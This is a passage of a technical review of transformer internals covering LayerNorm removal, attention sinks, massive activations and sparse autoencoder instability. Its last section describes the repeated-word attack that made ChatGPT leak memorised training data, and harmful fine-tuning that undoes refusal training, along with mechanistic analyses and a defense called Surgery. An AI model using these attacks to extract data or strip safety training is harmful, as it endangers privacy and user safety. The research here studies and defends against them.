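
Removing LayerNorm also disabled the entropy neurons, which act through the denominator of the final LayerNorm. In the original GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activation of any of the top three entropy neurons with its average raised the loss. In the model without LayerNorm, these neurons have the same kind of weights, but replacing their activations had no effect.

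The model without LayerNorm is overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions is 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original, and its calibration error is 0.034, up from about 0.02. Baroni and colleagues think the loss of the entropy neurons is only part of the reason. Some of the change may come from fine-tuning itself, because the figures compare the model with the original, not with the fine-tuned control. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened the entropy neurons, for reasons that remain unclear.

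Kanavalau and colleagues describe another possible cause, which follows from the loss function. Suppose there is no final normalization and we multiply the last residual-stream vector by $\alpha$. All the scores $z_i$ grow by the same factor, and at $\alpha=1$ the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{loss}}{d\alpha}=\sum_i p_i z_i-z_y,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $y$ is the correct token. If the correct token has the highest score, the weighted average of the scores is below $z_y$, so the rate is negative and a longer vector lowers the loss. With two tokens at scores of 2 and 0, for example, doubling the vector raises the probability of the first from 0.88 to 0.98. Training therefore keeps lengthening the vectors of tokens that the model already predicts correctly. With a final normalization, the length has no effect on the loss, and the model can become more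 confident only by changing the vector's direction or by enlarging later weights.

Kanavalau and colleagues observed this growth in small models trained on simple stories when they removed the final normalization, and they largely stopped it by adding a loss that held the vectors near a fixed length. The auxiliary loss that Baroni and colleagues used can't stop the growth, because its target is the current average length, which can grow along with the vectors. The growth could explain some of the overconfidence in the GPT-2 models. A direct test would compare the calibration of models that keep only the final normalization with that of models that have none.

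### From GPT-2 to larger models

The ICLR 2026 version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, and abstract. The 2025 abstract concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling," while the 2026 abstract concludes only that these models can perform comparably without it.

The added caution is reasonable because removal became less stable in the larger GPT-2 models, where gradients tended to explode while the value normalization was being replaced. The role of normalization may also change with model size. In a blog post about the work, Baroni and colleagues report that the top three entropy neurons have about a tenth as much effect in GPT-2 XL as in GPT-2 small, and raise confidence instead of lowering it. The team started to adapt the procedure to Pythia models but ran out of time, and their conference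 slides list the extension beyond GPT-2 XL as an open question. Modern models are also harder because many have larger massive activations, which a fixed divisor would not scale down as normalization does.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch with DynamicTanh in place of normalization. DynamicTanh applies an S-shaped function to each coordinate separately, so no coordinate affects how another is scaled. The model's perplexity was 10.0, compared with 10.1 for the same design with RMSNorm. A model of this size can therefore learn to predict text well without normalization's shared denominator. But DynamicTanh is itself nonlinear, and this result doesn't guarantee that normalization can be removed from a model already trained with it.

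### Separating sinks from massive activations

The DynamicTanh model is one of a series that Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design or training at a time. For each model, the table gives the largest activation in the residual stream and the share of heads with an attention sink at the first token.

| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
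| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Heads of width 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The three changes to normalization shrink the massive activations by a factor of 7 to 41 but leave the sinks in place. An RMSNorm after each block limits how much the block can add to the residual stream, so a single MLP can no longer write a value in the thousands. The last row has far fewer sinks but an activation ten times as large. Sinks and massive activations usually occur together in standard models, but each can occur without the other.

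Narrow heads have few sinks, probably because a head of width 8 has too little room to keep the sink's key apart from all the other keys. Shrinking the heads also reduces the total width of the attention block, so Sun and colleagues tested 512 heads of width 8, which have the same total width as the standard 32 heads of width 128. Only 11.0 percent of the 512 heads had a sink, so the width of each head matters even when the total width is unchanged. Narrow heads also made the model's predictions worse, with a perplexity of 10.7 even at the same total width.

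In the long-context run, the training loss counted only predictions with at least about a thousand tokens of preceding text. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, because a head can ignore distant text by attending to the first token. The measurement may explain part of the drop in sink rate. The sink rate follows a definition by Gu and colleagues, who compute it on inputs of 64 tokens. If Sun and colleagues used inputs that short, they tested the model at positions where it had not been trained to predict.

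Chen and colleagues tested their account of massive activations, as a brake on the large gradients at attention sinks, by giving the model another way to damp those gradients, called V-scale. It replaces each value vector $v$ with

$$\hat v=\frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2+C}\,v,$$

where training sets $C$ for each head. The factor is close to 1 for long value vectors and close to 0 for short ones, which sinks usually have. If $\|v\|^2$ is a tenth of $C$, the factor is 0.09, and the gradient shrinks by the same factor in every direction except along $v$, where it shrinks less.

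In a 0.3-billion-parameter model, V-scale reduced the first token's gradient from about 40 times the average of the other early tokens to about 6 times. The massive activations became much smaller, but the sinks remained. The results were similar at 1 billion parameters, and V-scale barely changed that model's scores on standard tests.

V-scale also shortens the value vectors that the model uses to make predictions, which could itself have reduced the massive activations. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained a control at 0.3 billion parameters that applies V-scale only to the gradients and leaves the value vectors unchanged. The massive activations shrank in this model too, which is good evidence that a large part of their size comes from how gradients behave in training rather than from anything the model needs to make a prediction.

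### Designs with a separate no-op

If heads send surplus attention to the first token, a design that lets them attend to nothing should have fewer sinks. Sigmoid attention allows this because it turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 without dividing by a total, so the weights don't have to sum to one. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with sigmoid attention, and the models developed no attention sinks. The toy models with ReLU attention gave the same result, so the sum-to-one rule appears to be a main cause of sinks in real language models as well.

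A smaller change keeps softmax but adds 1 to its denominator:

$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

Adding 1 to the softmax denominator has the same effect as adding a token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. If a head has only two tokens to attend to and both score −10, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.5, while this version gives each about 0.00005, so the head outputs almost nothing. Replacing the 1 with $e^{b}$, where $b$ is learned separately for each head, gives a learned sink term. The head's threshold is then a single number in the weights, so an analyst doesn't have to work it out from the first token's key.

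Gated attention instead multiplies a head's output by a separately computed gate. Shangwen Sun and colleagues compared several kinds of gate in the same 7-billion-parameter design, following work by Qiu and colleagues (2025).

| What determines the gate | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No gate | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Current residual stream, one gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
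| Current residual stream, one gate for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (a learned constant per head) | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| The token's position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| The token's embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

The sinks nearly disappear only when each head has its own gate that can respond to the context. A learned constant can permanently weaken a head but hardly affects the sinks. This is the best evidence so far that sinks in language models work as input-dependent switches, which experiments on already trained models had only suggested. The gate also makes the switch easier to study, because it is an explicit number for each head and token that a circuit diagram could include as a node.

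A recent design adds a second sum-to-one rule. In a standard transformer, each layer reads the plain sum of all earlier outputs. With attention residuals, it reads a weighted average instead,

$$h_\ell=\sum_{i<\ell}\alpha_{i\to\ell}\,s_i,\qquad \sum_{i<\ell}\alpha_{i\to\ell}=1,$$

where $s_i$ is the output of an earlier layer (or the starting state) and a softmax sets the weights for each token. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, converted Llama 3.2 1B to this design by training it further. Attention to the start token became more concentrated, and the largest activation rose from below 5 to as much as 28. The figure for the original model is hard to reconcile with the massive activations that Mao and colleagues found in Llama 3.2 1B, so the two papers probably measured different quantities.

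Luo and colleagues then added 1 to the denominator of both softmaxes and lowered the weight of layers whose heads mostly attended to nothing. Together, these changes reduced the largest activation by 82 percent compared with plain attention residuals, averaged over three models. The result fits the idea that forcing a softmax to assign all its weight to tokens or layers encourages extreme values, but the second change makes it harder to attribute the reduction to the softmax change alone.

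Attention residuals would also complicate circuit analysis, because the final vector becomes a weighted sum of component outputs, with weights that vary with the token. An attribution method would have to explain these weights or freeze them, as current methods do with attention patterns.

### Parts that a model uses but doesn't need

Ablating GPT-2 Medium's entropy neurons raises the loss, yet the version without LayerNorm, where these neurons do nothing, predicts text nearly as accurately as the original. These findings are compatible because ablation tests whether one particular model's weights depend on a part, while retraining tests whether some set of weights can perform well without it. The 2026 wording follows from a retraining experiment, but the 2025 abstract's claim that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role does not.

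The difference between what a model needs to train well and what it depends on once trained is larger for massive activations. They may arise mostly from the behavior of gradients, and models trained with V-scale do well with much smaller ones. But zeroing them in Llama 2 7B reduces accuracy to the level of guessing, because the model's other weights developed alongside them.

Retraining can also move a function to another part of the model. When Sun and colleagues added gates that respond to context, the sinks disappeared but the heads could still switch off. The absence of sinks therefore isn't evidence that switching heads off is useless. The run trained only on later positions is harder to explain this way, since it had few sinks, no gates and normal perplexity. Switching heads off may be less useful in that run, or the heads may switch off in a way that the sink rate doesn't measure.

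Equal average loss is also weak evidence that two models behave the same. GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had almost the same median loss on the Pile as the original but failed catastrophically on three sequences. A behavior that matters on only a few tokens, such as the decision to refuse a request, could change a lot without affecting the average. The GPT-2 experiments can't test this for refusal, because the models weren't trained to refuse.

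The GPT-2 models without LayerNorm are still useful for circuit analysis because they make direct logit attribution exact. But they have fewer sinks, ordinary activations at the first token and no working entropy neurons, so a circuit found in one of them may not carry over to the original GPT-2. A researcher would have to test it there first, with the normalization denominators free to change.

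## Tests of sparse autoencoders on high-norm activations

Leaving high-norm tokens out of SAE training worsens a model's predictions at those tokens, but including them also causes problems. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on all tokens of ten language models and found that massive activations distort the two standard measurements of an SAE, which are how well it reconstructs the activations and which of its features matter most. Both distortions affect features unrelated to attention sinks.

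The cause is a single direction, PC1, along which activations vary most. It accounts for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of these models. The huge values that early MLPs write at a few tokens are enough to make PC1 this dominant. If 99 tokens have vectors of length 10 in scattered directions and one token has a vector of length 300, that one token supplies about 90 percent of the total squared length. In GPT-2, only 1.4 percent of tokens have unusually long vectors, yet PC1 accounts for 97 percent of the variance.

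### Important features that fail to recur

For most models, Delisle and Tan trained five SAEs that differed only in random seed, each with 64 active features per token. They ranked the features by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each one to zero in the reconstruction. They counted a feature as recurring if another run had a feature pointing in a similar direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

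In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. We would expect the opposite, because the model and its data should constrain important features more than others. The table gives the percentage of features that recur.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | All features | Top 50 | Top 50, SAE trained without PC1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
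| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

An SAE could represent PC1 with one feature that points along it, but it can do equally well with several tilted ones. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. Two features tilted away from $v$ by an angle $\theta$ are

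$$d_{\pm}=\cos\theta\,v\pm\sin\theta\,u,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad v=\frac{d_++d_-}{2\cos\theta}.$$

The sideways parts of the tilted features, which Delisle and Tan call tiles, cancel. This works for any $u$ and any tilt, so there are infinitely many exact solutions, and each training run produces a different one. Each model has between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1 percent of its features, and they recur in at most 2.6 percent of cases. On tokens with massive activations, the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B use about 63 of their 64 active features for directions that overlap with PC1.

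The cancellation also explains why tiles look so important. With a tilt of 80 degrees and a PC1 component of length 100, each of the two features needs an activation of 288. Removing both leaves an error of length 100, but removing only one leaves an error of length 288, almost all of it in the sideways direction $u$, where the original vector had no component. Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the sideways part of each top-50 feature, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this did 88 to 100 percent as much damage as removing the whole feature.

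Researchers use rankings like this to choose features for circuits, so a circuit for one of these models could consist largely of features that a second SAE would lack. Ranking by gradients takes less compute but did not help, since only 12.5 percent of the top 50 features recurred in GPT-2 and none did in Qwen-2.5-7B. The choice of ablation matters more. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's nonzero activations with other nonzero values of the same feature, 83 percent of the top 50 recurred in GPT-2, though only 27.5 percent did in Pythia-1.4B.

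These SAEs use the TopK rule, which limits how many features are active but not how large their activations are. In the example, two tilted features need a total activation of 576 where one aligned feature would need 100, yet the two solutions score equally well under TopK. A penalty on activation size should therefore discourage tilted solutions. Adding this penalty to SAE training on GPT-2 raised recurrence among the top 50 from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1 percent. This is strong evidence that the instability comes from the training objective and not from any inherent difficulty in identifying GPT-2's important features.

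### How total error understates the rest

The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. Let $w$ be PC1's share of the variance. The error along PC1 is perpendicular to the error in all other directions, so their squared lengths add, and the total fraction is a weighted average:

$$F_{\text{total}}=w\,F_{\text{PC1}}+(1-w)\,F_{\text{rest}}.$$

Each $F$ is the squared error in those directions divided by the variance in the same directions. The SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, and it contributes less than 0.3 percent of their total error. Dropping the first term gives

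$$F_{\text{rest}}\approx\frac{F_{\text{total}}}{1-w}.$$

In GPT-2, $w$ is about 0.97, so the factor is $1/0.03$, or about 33. An SAE that leaves 0.4 percent of the total variance unexplained therefore misses about 13 percent of the variance outside PC1. With less rounding ($w=0.9685$ and 0.443 percent), the formula gives 14.1 percent, the same value Delisle and Tan measured directly.

| Model | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 | The same, SAE trained without PC1 |
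| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.44% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.86% | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.67% | 20.8% | 20.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.67% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

The Qwen SAE explains 99.96 percent of the variance but leaves a third of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Its total error is about 180 times smaller than that of the SAE for Gemma-2-9B, but its error outside PC1 is larger.

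Most of the information an analyst wants about a text lies outside the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers on GPT-2's activations for four tasks, including sentiment and news topics. Average accuracy was 80.0 percent whether or not they removed PC1 first, and 38.2 percent with PC1 alone.

PC1 still affects the models' predictions. Setting every token's PC1 component to the overall average raised the loss of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.60 to 4.61. Setting it to the average for the token's position left the loss at 2.60, which fits the finding that massive activations work as constants. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the overall average raised the loss from 2.58 to 8.44. The position average also raised it, to 4.44, probably because many of the model's massive activations occur at tokens whose position varies.

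### Training without PC1

The repair, which Delisle and Tan call bypass, follows from this. Let $x$ be an activation and $\mu$ the average activation. The SAE learns to rebuild only

$$x_{\perp}=(x-\mu)-\big(v\cdot(x-\mu)\big)v,$$

and the removed component and the average go back in afterward, before the language model reads the result. The model keeps the signal it needs for its attention sinks, and the SAE no longer has to represent it.

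In the models where the top features had recurred less often than the others, bypass raised their recurrence to between 73 and 99.5 percent. It also reduced the error outside PC1 in every model, by 33.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5 percent in the others. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced Qwen's real activations, loss rose by 0.065 with bypass and 0.115 without it, a 44 percent smaller increase. The extra PC1 number gives bypass a small advantage, but with 63 features instead of 64 to offset this, it kept 99.4 percent of the gain in Qwen and 68 to 80 percent in three other models.

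Someone with an existing SAE can instead rank only the features that don't overlap with PC1. This excludes 0.7 to 3.9 percent of features and raises recurrence among the top 50 about as much as bypass does, without retraining.

Features chosen in either way are also more useful for changing a model's behavior. Delisle and Tan selected five features from the top 50 and replaced their activations in a sentence with a plural subject with those from a sentence with a singular subject, or the reverse. A trial succeeded if the model switched between "is" and "are", but did not switch when only another noun in the sentence changed. With the original ranking, the success rate was zero in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Excluding the features that overlap with PC1 raised it to 9.0, 31.9 and 4.2 percent, respectively. These rates are still low, so better rankings solve only part of the problem.

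Other tests gave mixed results. After bypass, descriptions of the top features written by language models predicted the features' activity better in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the Pythia models, but worse in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The performance of classifiers that used 20 SAE features changed by less than one percentage point on average. Recurrence across all features stayed between 44 and 68 percent, so removing PC1 fixes the instability of the top-ranked features but not the general instability of SAEs.

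### Where the problem is mild

The two Gemma 2 models have the lowest PC1 shares, and their top features recur more often than average even without a repair. This holds for rankings by ablation, but when Delisle and Tan ranked features by gradients, only 16 percent of the top 50 recurred in Gemma-2-9B. The problem also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds 93 percent of the variance in the middle of the model but only 11 percent after the last block, where 96 percent of the top features recur.

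SAEs that penalize the size of activations, an older design, have top-50 recurrence of 95 to 100 percent in every model tested.

Preprocessing largely prevents the error in reported fit for many public SAEs. In the Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI GPT-2 collections, the typical reconstruction error outside PC1 is only 2 to 5 percent larger than the total. OpenAI normalizes each activation before encoding it, and the other two collections exclude start markers. In Gemma Scope 2, however, the reconstruction error outside PC1 is typically about twice the total.

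Excluding the first token works in some models but not others. It reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97 to 4 percent in GPT-2 and from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. But PC1 still accounts for 92 percent in Pythia-1.4B and 99.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B, where other tokens also have massive activations. Qwen Scope's developers instead filtered all activations with extreme norms out of the training data. On the remaining tokens, the SAEs' error outside PC1 is close to their total error, but on all tokens it is typically about 99 times the total error. Part of that gap arises because the SAEs weren't trained on the extreme tokens.

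### Features that detect the norm

*Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) describes a related problem with the length of every token's vector. An ordinary SAE scores a feature by the dot product of its encoder vector $w_i$ with the activation $x$, which equals $\|w_i\|\,\|x\|\cos(x,w_i)$. A long activation therefore gets high scores even from features that match it poorly. If $w_i$ has length 1, an activation of length 100 with a cosine of 0.6 scores 60, and one of length 1,000 with a cosine of 0.1 scores 100. Their SAEs keep only the highest scores across a batch of tokens, so they keep the poor match over the better one. The transformer's next block reads a normalized copy of each activation, without this difference in length.

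They replaced the score with

$$s_i(x)=e^{b}\,\|x\|^{a}\cos(x,w_i)+c_i,$$

where training sets $a$, $b$ and $c_i$. With $a=1$ this is the ordinary score up to a constant factor, and with $a=0$ it depends only on direction. In one version all features share $a$ and $b$, and in another each feature has its own.

The main test used SAEs with 65,536 features, trained on 500 million tokens at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. The researchers measured how well the single best features identified the category in each of eight text classification datasets. Average accuracy was 66.7 percent for the ordinary SAE and 81.3 percent for the version with separate exponents. Both explained 77 percent of the variance.

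Most of the gain came from features that the ordinary SAE did not have. The two SAEs shared 8,661 features, and when only those were used, the gap shrank to 2 points. The ordinary SAE's other 55,789 features had 86 percent of their activations on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. Removing features chosen for a category also had fewer side effects with the cosine SAE. With 500 features removed, the intended effect was 21.8 times the unintended one, compared with 1.4 times for the ordinary SAE.

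Delisle and Tan measured the same model and layer and found that PC1 holds 99 percent of the variance if all tokens are included. Some of the norm-detecting features may therefore be tiles. But tiles made up only about 1 percent of the features in their own SAEs, far too few to account for most of the 55,789.

Naihin and Stambler also argue that the learned exponents count against using the norm, since the shared $a$ reached only 0.26 and no feature's own exponent exceeded 0.5. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because all the exponents started at 0. At layer 27, their average rose from about 0.01 after 5 million tokens to 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million, so they may still have been rising when training stopped.

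The advantage has several exceptions:

- On sentiment, the ordinary SAE was better by 3.5 points, possibly because the norm carries useful information there.
- In Gemma-2-2B, the gain was only 3.4 points. A comparison of three Qwen3 models also found the smallest gain in the smallest model.
- A language model judged about 20 percent of features interpretable in both kinds of SAE. The ordinary SAE's extra features may thus encode something that the eight datasets don't test.
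- In deep layers of Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and Falcon-7B, which use LayerNorm, cosine scoring lost its advantage.

Naihin and Stambler suggest that LayerNorm's mean subtraction lets some information about the norm into the block, though they acknowledge that they have not tested this explanation. It is doubtful, because doubling a vector leaves LayerNorm's output unchanged, as it does RMSNorm's.

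### Swapping directions and norms

The case for cosine scoring assumes that the model makes little use of the norm. To test this without an SAE, Naihin and Stambler took 500 random pairs of tokens at each of three layers in Qwen3-8B. They gave one token either the other's direction or the other's norm, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Swapping directions changed the output 219 times as much as swapping norms. The ratio grew with depth, from 87 at the shallowest of the three layers to 2,560 at the deepest.

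*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) similarly finds, across eighteen open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, that behavior depends on a vector's direction and not its magnitude. Together, these results are good evidence that the norm has little effect on what blocks compute. This limits how much information could be hidden in the norm, because a block can't use information that exists only in a vector's length.

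The figure of 219 exaggerates the difference because the direction swap is a larger change than the norm swap. For example, if two perpendicular vectors have lengths of 200 and 220, giving the first one the second's direction moves it by 283, while giving it the second's length moves it by 20. When Naihin and Stambler instead multiplied norms by factors between 0.5 and 5, and compared this with replacing the direction at random, direction mattered only 2.2 to 11.6 times as much as norm.

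Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared rotating a token's vector with changing its length, moving the vector the same distance either way. They did this to every token in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, where vectors typically have lengths of 15 to 25. At a distance of 1, rotation raised the loss 42.9 times as much as a change of length. The ratio was 5.4 at a distance of 5 and 1.4 at a distance of 20.

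On subject-verb agreement, changing lengths hurt accuracy more than rotation did, reversing the earlier order. The test checks whether the model gives "The dogs run" a higher probability than "The dogs runs". At a distance of 5, changing lengths cut accuracy from 89.5 to 69.1 percent, while rotation cut it only to 87.9 percent. Length probably matters here because later blocks' outputs have less effect on a longer vector. The test used only 200 sentence pairs. The result also may not apply to Llama or Qwen, because Vardhan and Teja found different patterns in models with RMSNorm.

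Freezing the normalization denominator would not be safe even if blocks ignored the norm completely. Entropy neurons, for example, change the final vector's direction as well as its length, so they would still affect the model's confidence through the final normalization.

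## Evidence on safety failures, refusal and safety training

When asked to repeat one word many times, some language models eventually stop and write unrelated text. Of the safety failures researchers have linked to attention sinks, normalization or position encoding, this one has the strongest evidence, because researchers found the neurons involved and edited them. The evidence on refusal is weaker. It includes a correlation between attention sinks and harmful fine-tuning, and a theory in which normalization is one of several possible reasons jailbreaks work.

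### Repeated words mistaken for the first token

The repeated-token failure matters for safety because it made ChatGPT stop following instructions and reveal text memorized from its training data, as Nasr and colleagues reported in 2023. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues traced the failure in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, studying Llama 2 7B in the most detail (*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, 2025).

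Llama 2 recognizes the first token of a text by its attention output in the first layer. Heads in that layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one, but the first token can attend only to itself. Its attention output therefore comes entirely from its own value vector, whereas later tokens get a mixture of other tokens' values. This difference lets a single neuron in the first MLP separate first tokens from all others perfectly. Two neurons in the second layer's MLP then write the large values that turn the first token into an attention sink. Other researchers had already linked one of them, neuron 7890, to the model's massive activations.

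A long run of one word defeats this way of recognizing the first token. Suppose a prompt has $k$ ordinary tokens followed by $n$ copies of a token with value vector $v$, and all attention scores lie between $-B$ and $B$. A first-layer head at the last copy then outputs, before its output matrix,

$$w_n\,p+(1-w_n)\,v,\qquad w_n\le\frac{k\,e^{2B}}{k\,e^{2B}+n},$$

where $w_n$ is the share of attention on the ordinary tokens and $p$ is the weighted average of their values. As $n$ grows, $w_n$ goes to zero and the output approaches $v$. This is also what the head would output if the token stood alone at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove that the same holds for the whole transformer. As the run gets longer, the model's representation of the last copy converges to its representation of that token by itself.

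Position encoding is part of the cause. RoPE does not change the values, so in the first layer every copy of a token has the same value vector, whatever its position. The theorem covers any bounded position encoding that acts only on queries and keys, but not GPT-2's learned position vectors, which make the copies differ from the start.

In all four models, the residual-stream vectors of the copies grow toward the length of a normal first token's vector as the run gets longer. In Llama 1 and Llama 2, the copies also receive about as much attention in later layers as an ordinary sink. This probably leaves the heads with less attention for the rest of the prompt, including the instruction to repeat the word. Yona and colleagues do not trace how the extra sinks lead to the particular text the model writes.

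### Causal tests and a repair

To find the responsible neurons, Yona and colleagues ranked early MLP neurons by the length of the vector each writes at the first token, then zeroed the top candidates. In each model, zeroing one or two neurons greatly shortened the vectors of both the first token and the repeated words, so the same neurons produce the real sink and the false ones.

Zeroing these neurons everywhere would be a poor fix because Llama 2 7B depends on its massive activations. The researchers' patch leaves the neuron unchanged at the real first token and, at all later positions, sets it to its value at the second token, where it is normally inactive. In the examples they show, the patched model keeps repeating the word. The table shows the change in score on five standard tests, in percentage points.

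| Test | Llama 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. That seems fair for the two Llama models, except for Llama 1's drop on TruthfulQA. All five of Mistral's scores fell slightly.

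The patch for Llama 2 changes a single neuron, so its success is good evidence that the false sinks cause the divergence. But the evidence for this link comes from a few examples, without a success rate over many prompts. The patch probably also weakens the massive activations that Llama 2 7B normally has at the first period or newline. If so, the stable scores suggest that the model does not need these extra sinks, at least on short test questions.

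Several parts of the failure are still unexplained. Some words, such as "dust", do not become sinks in Llama 2 however often they are repeated. The first-layer behavior described above was unique to Llama 2, so the other models must detect the first token in some other way. Yona and colleagues explain why the model diverges, but they don't know why disrupted sinks lead it to reproduce its training data, which is the privacy problem that first drew attention to the failure.

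Ordinary circuit methods could find part of this mechanism, because the neurons that create the sinks are in an MLP. But an attribution graph would treat the heads' attention to the repeated words as fixed, and a sparse autoencoder trained without high-norm tokens would lack suitable features for those words.

### Sink divergence in harmful fine-tuning

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can undo the model's training to refuse. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied whether attention sinks are involved and built a defense based on them.

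They define a head's sink value $\alpha_h$ as the average attention that all other tokens give to the sink token. They then compare two sets of texts, one with harmful requests followed by harmful answers and the other with harmful requests followed by refusals. The sink divergence of head $h$ is

$$d_h=\alpha_h(\text{harmful answers})-\alpha_h(\text{refusals}).$$

If a head gives the sink 60 percent of its attention on harmful answers and 50 percent on refusals, its divergence is 0.1.

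About half of the heads have a positive divergence, and Liu and colleagues found that the number of such heads rises when the fine-tuning data contain more harmful examples. With an existing defense called Lisa, it rose from 553 to 580 of Llama 3 8B's 1,024 heads as the harmful share of the data went from zero to 50 percent, a shift of less than 3 percent of the heads. The fine-tuned model's rate of unsafe answers to new malicious requests also rose, from 14.8 to 20.1 percent, as the harmful share went from 10 to 40 percent.

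This is a correlation, and adding harmful data changes a model in many other ways. The even split between positive and negative heads is weak evidence for two kinds of head, because random differences centered on zero would split the same way. Harmful answers and refusals also differ in length, wording and topic, any of which could affect how much attention the first token gets.

To test for a causal link, Liu and colleagues switched off heads from each group and measured how harmful the model became. The paper contradicts itself about the result. One sentence says that switching off more of the positive heads makes the model more harmful, but the figure caption and the experiment's conclusions say it makes the model less harmful. Only the second version fits the paper's hypothesis that positive heads help the model learn harmful behavior.

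The no-op account of sinks would fit the first version better. On that account, a head with a positive divergence is less active when the model writes a harmful answer than when it refuses. Such a head may contribute to refusal, and if so, switching it off should make the model more harmful. The experiment can't support either reading until someone repeats it.

### A defense that penalizes sink divergence

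The defense adds a penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss $f(w)$:

$$f(w)+\frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max(0,d_h),$$

where $H$ is the number of heads and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, normally 300. Heads with a negative divergence add nothing. If half of the heads had a divergence of 0.02 and the rest were negative, the penalty would be 3, which is large compared with a typical prediction loss. After training with this penalty, more than 96 percent of heads had moved toward a negative divergence.

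In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, 10 percent of them harmful and the rest math word problems. For new malicious requests, the table gives the percentage of answers that a classifier judged unsafe, with accuracy on the math problems in parentheses.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best of six other defenses | Surgery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.6 (64.7) | 14.8 (69.5) | 8.9 (68.5) |
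| Gemma 2 9B | 27.3 (77.0) | 9.5 (80.4) | 8.2 (77.1) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3 (90.7) | 17.2 (90.8) | 11.3 (89.7) |

The defense also worked on two other sets of malicious requests. On HarmBench, 9.5 percent of Llama 3 8B's answers were unsafe with the defense, compared with 20.75 percent with the best alternative and 28.75 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. The defense added only about three minutes of training time and 5 gigabytes of memory. But on Gemma, its advantage over the best alternative was only 1.3 points, and math accuracy was 3.3 points lower.

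These results show that the defense works in the settings tested, but not that it works because of attention sinks. The penalty brings harmful answers and refusals into training, and changing sink values requires changing weights that affect much else. The defense also reduced unsafe answers from 15.1 to 5.5 percent in Llama 3 8B when the customer's data contained no harmful examples, so there it can't have worked by stopping the model from learning from harmful customer data. It may act partly as additional safety training.

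The effect of the penalty's strength is also inconsistent. Raising $\lambda$ from 300 to 500 slightly reduced unsafe answers in Llama 3 8B, from 8.9 to 8.4 percent, but nearly doubled them in Qwen2.5 14B, from 11.3 to 22.2 percent. Math accuracy also fell, so training may have become unstable. Still, the reversal is a reason to doubt that less sink divergence always makes a model safer.

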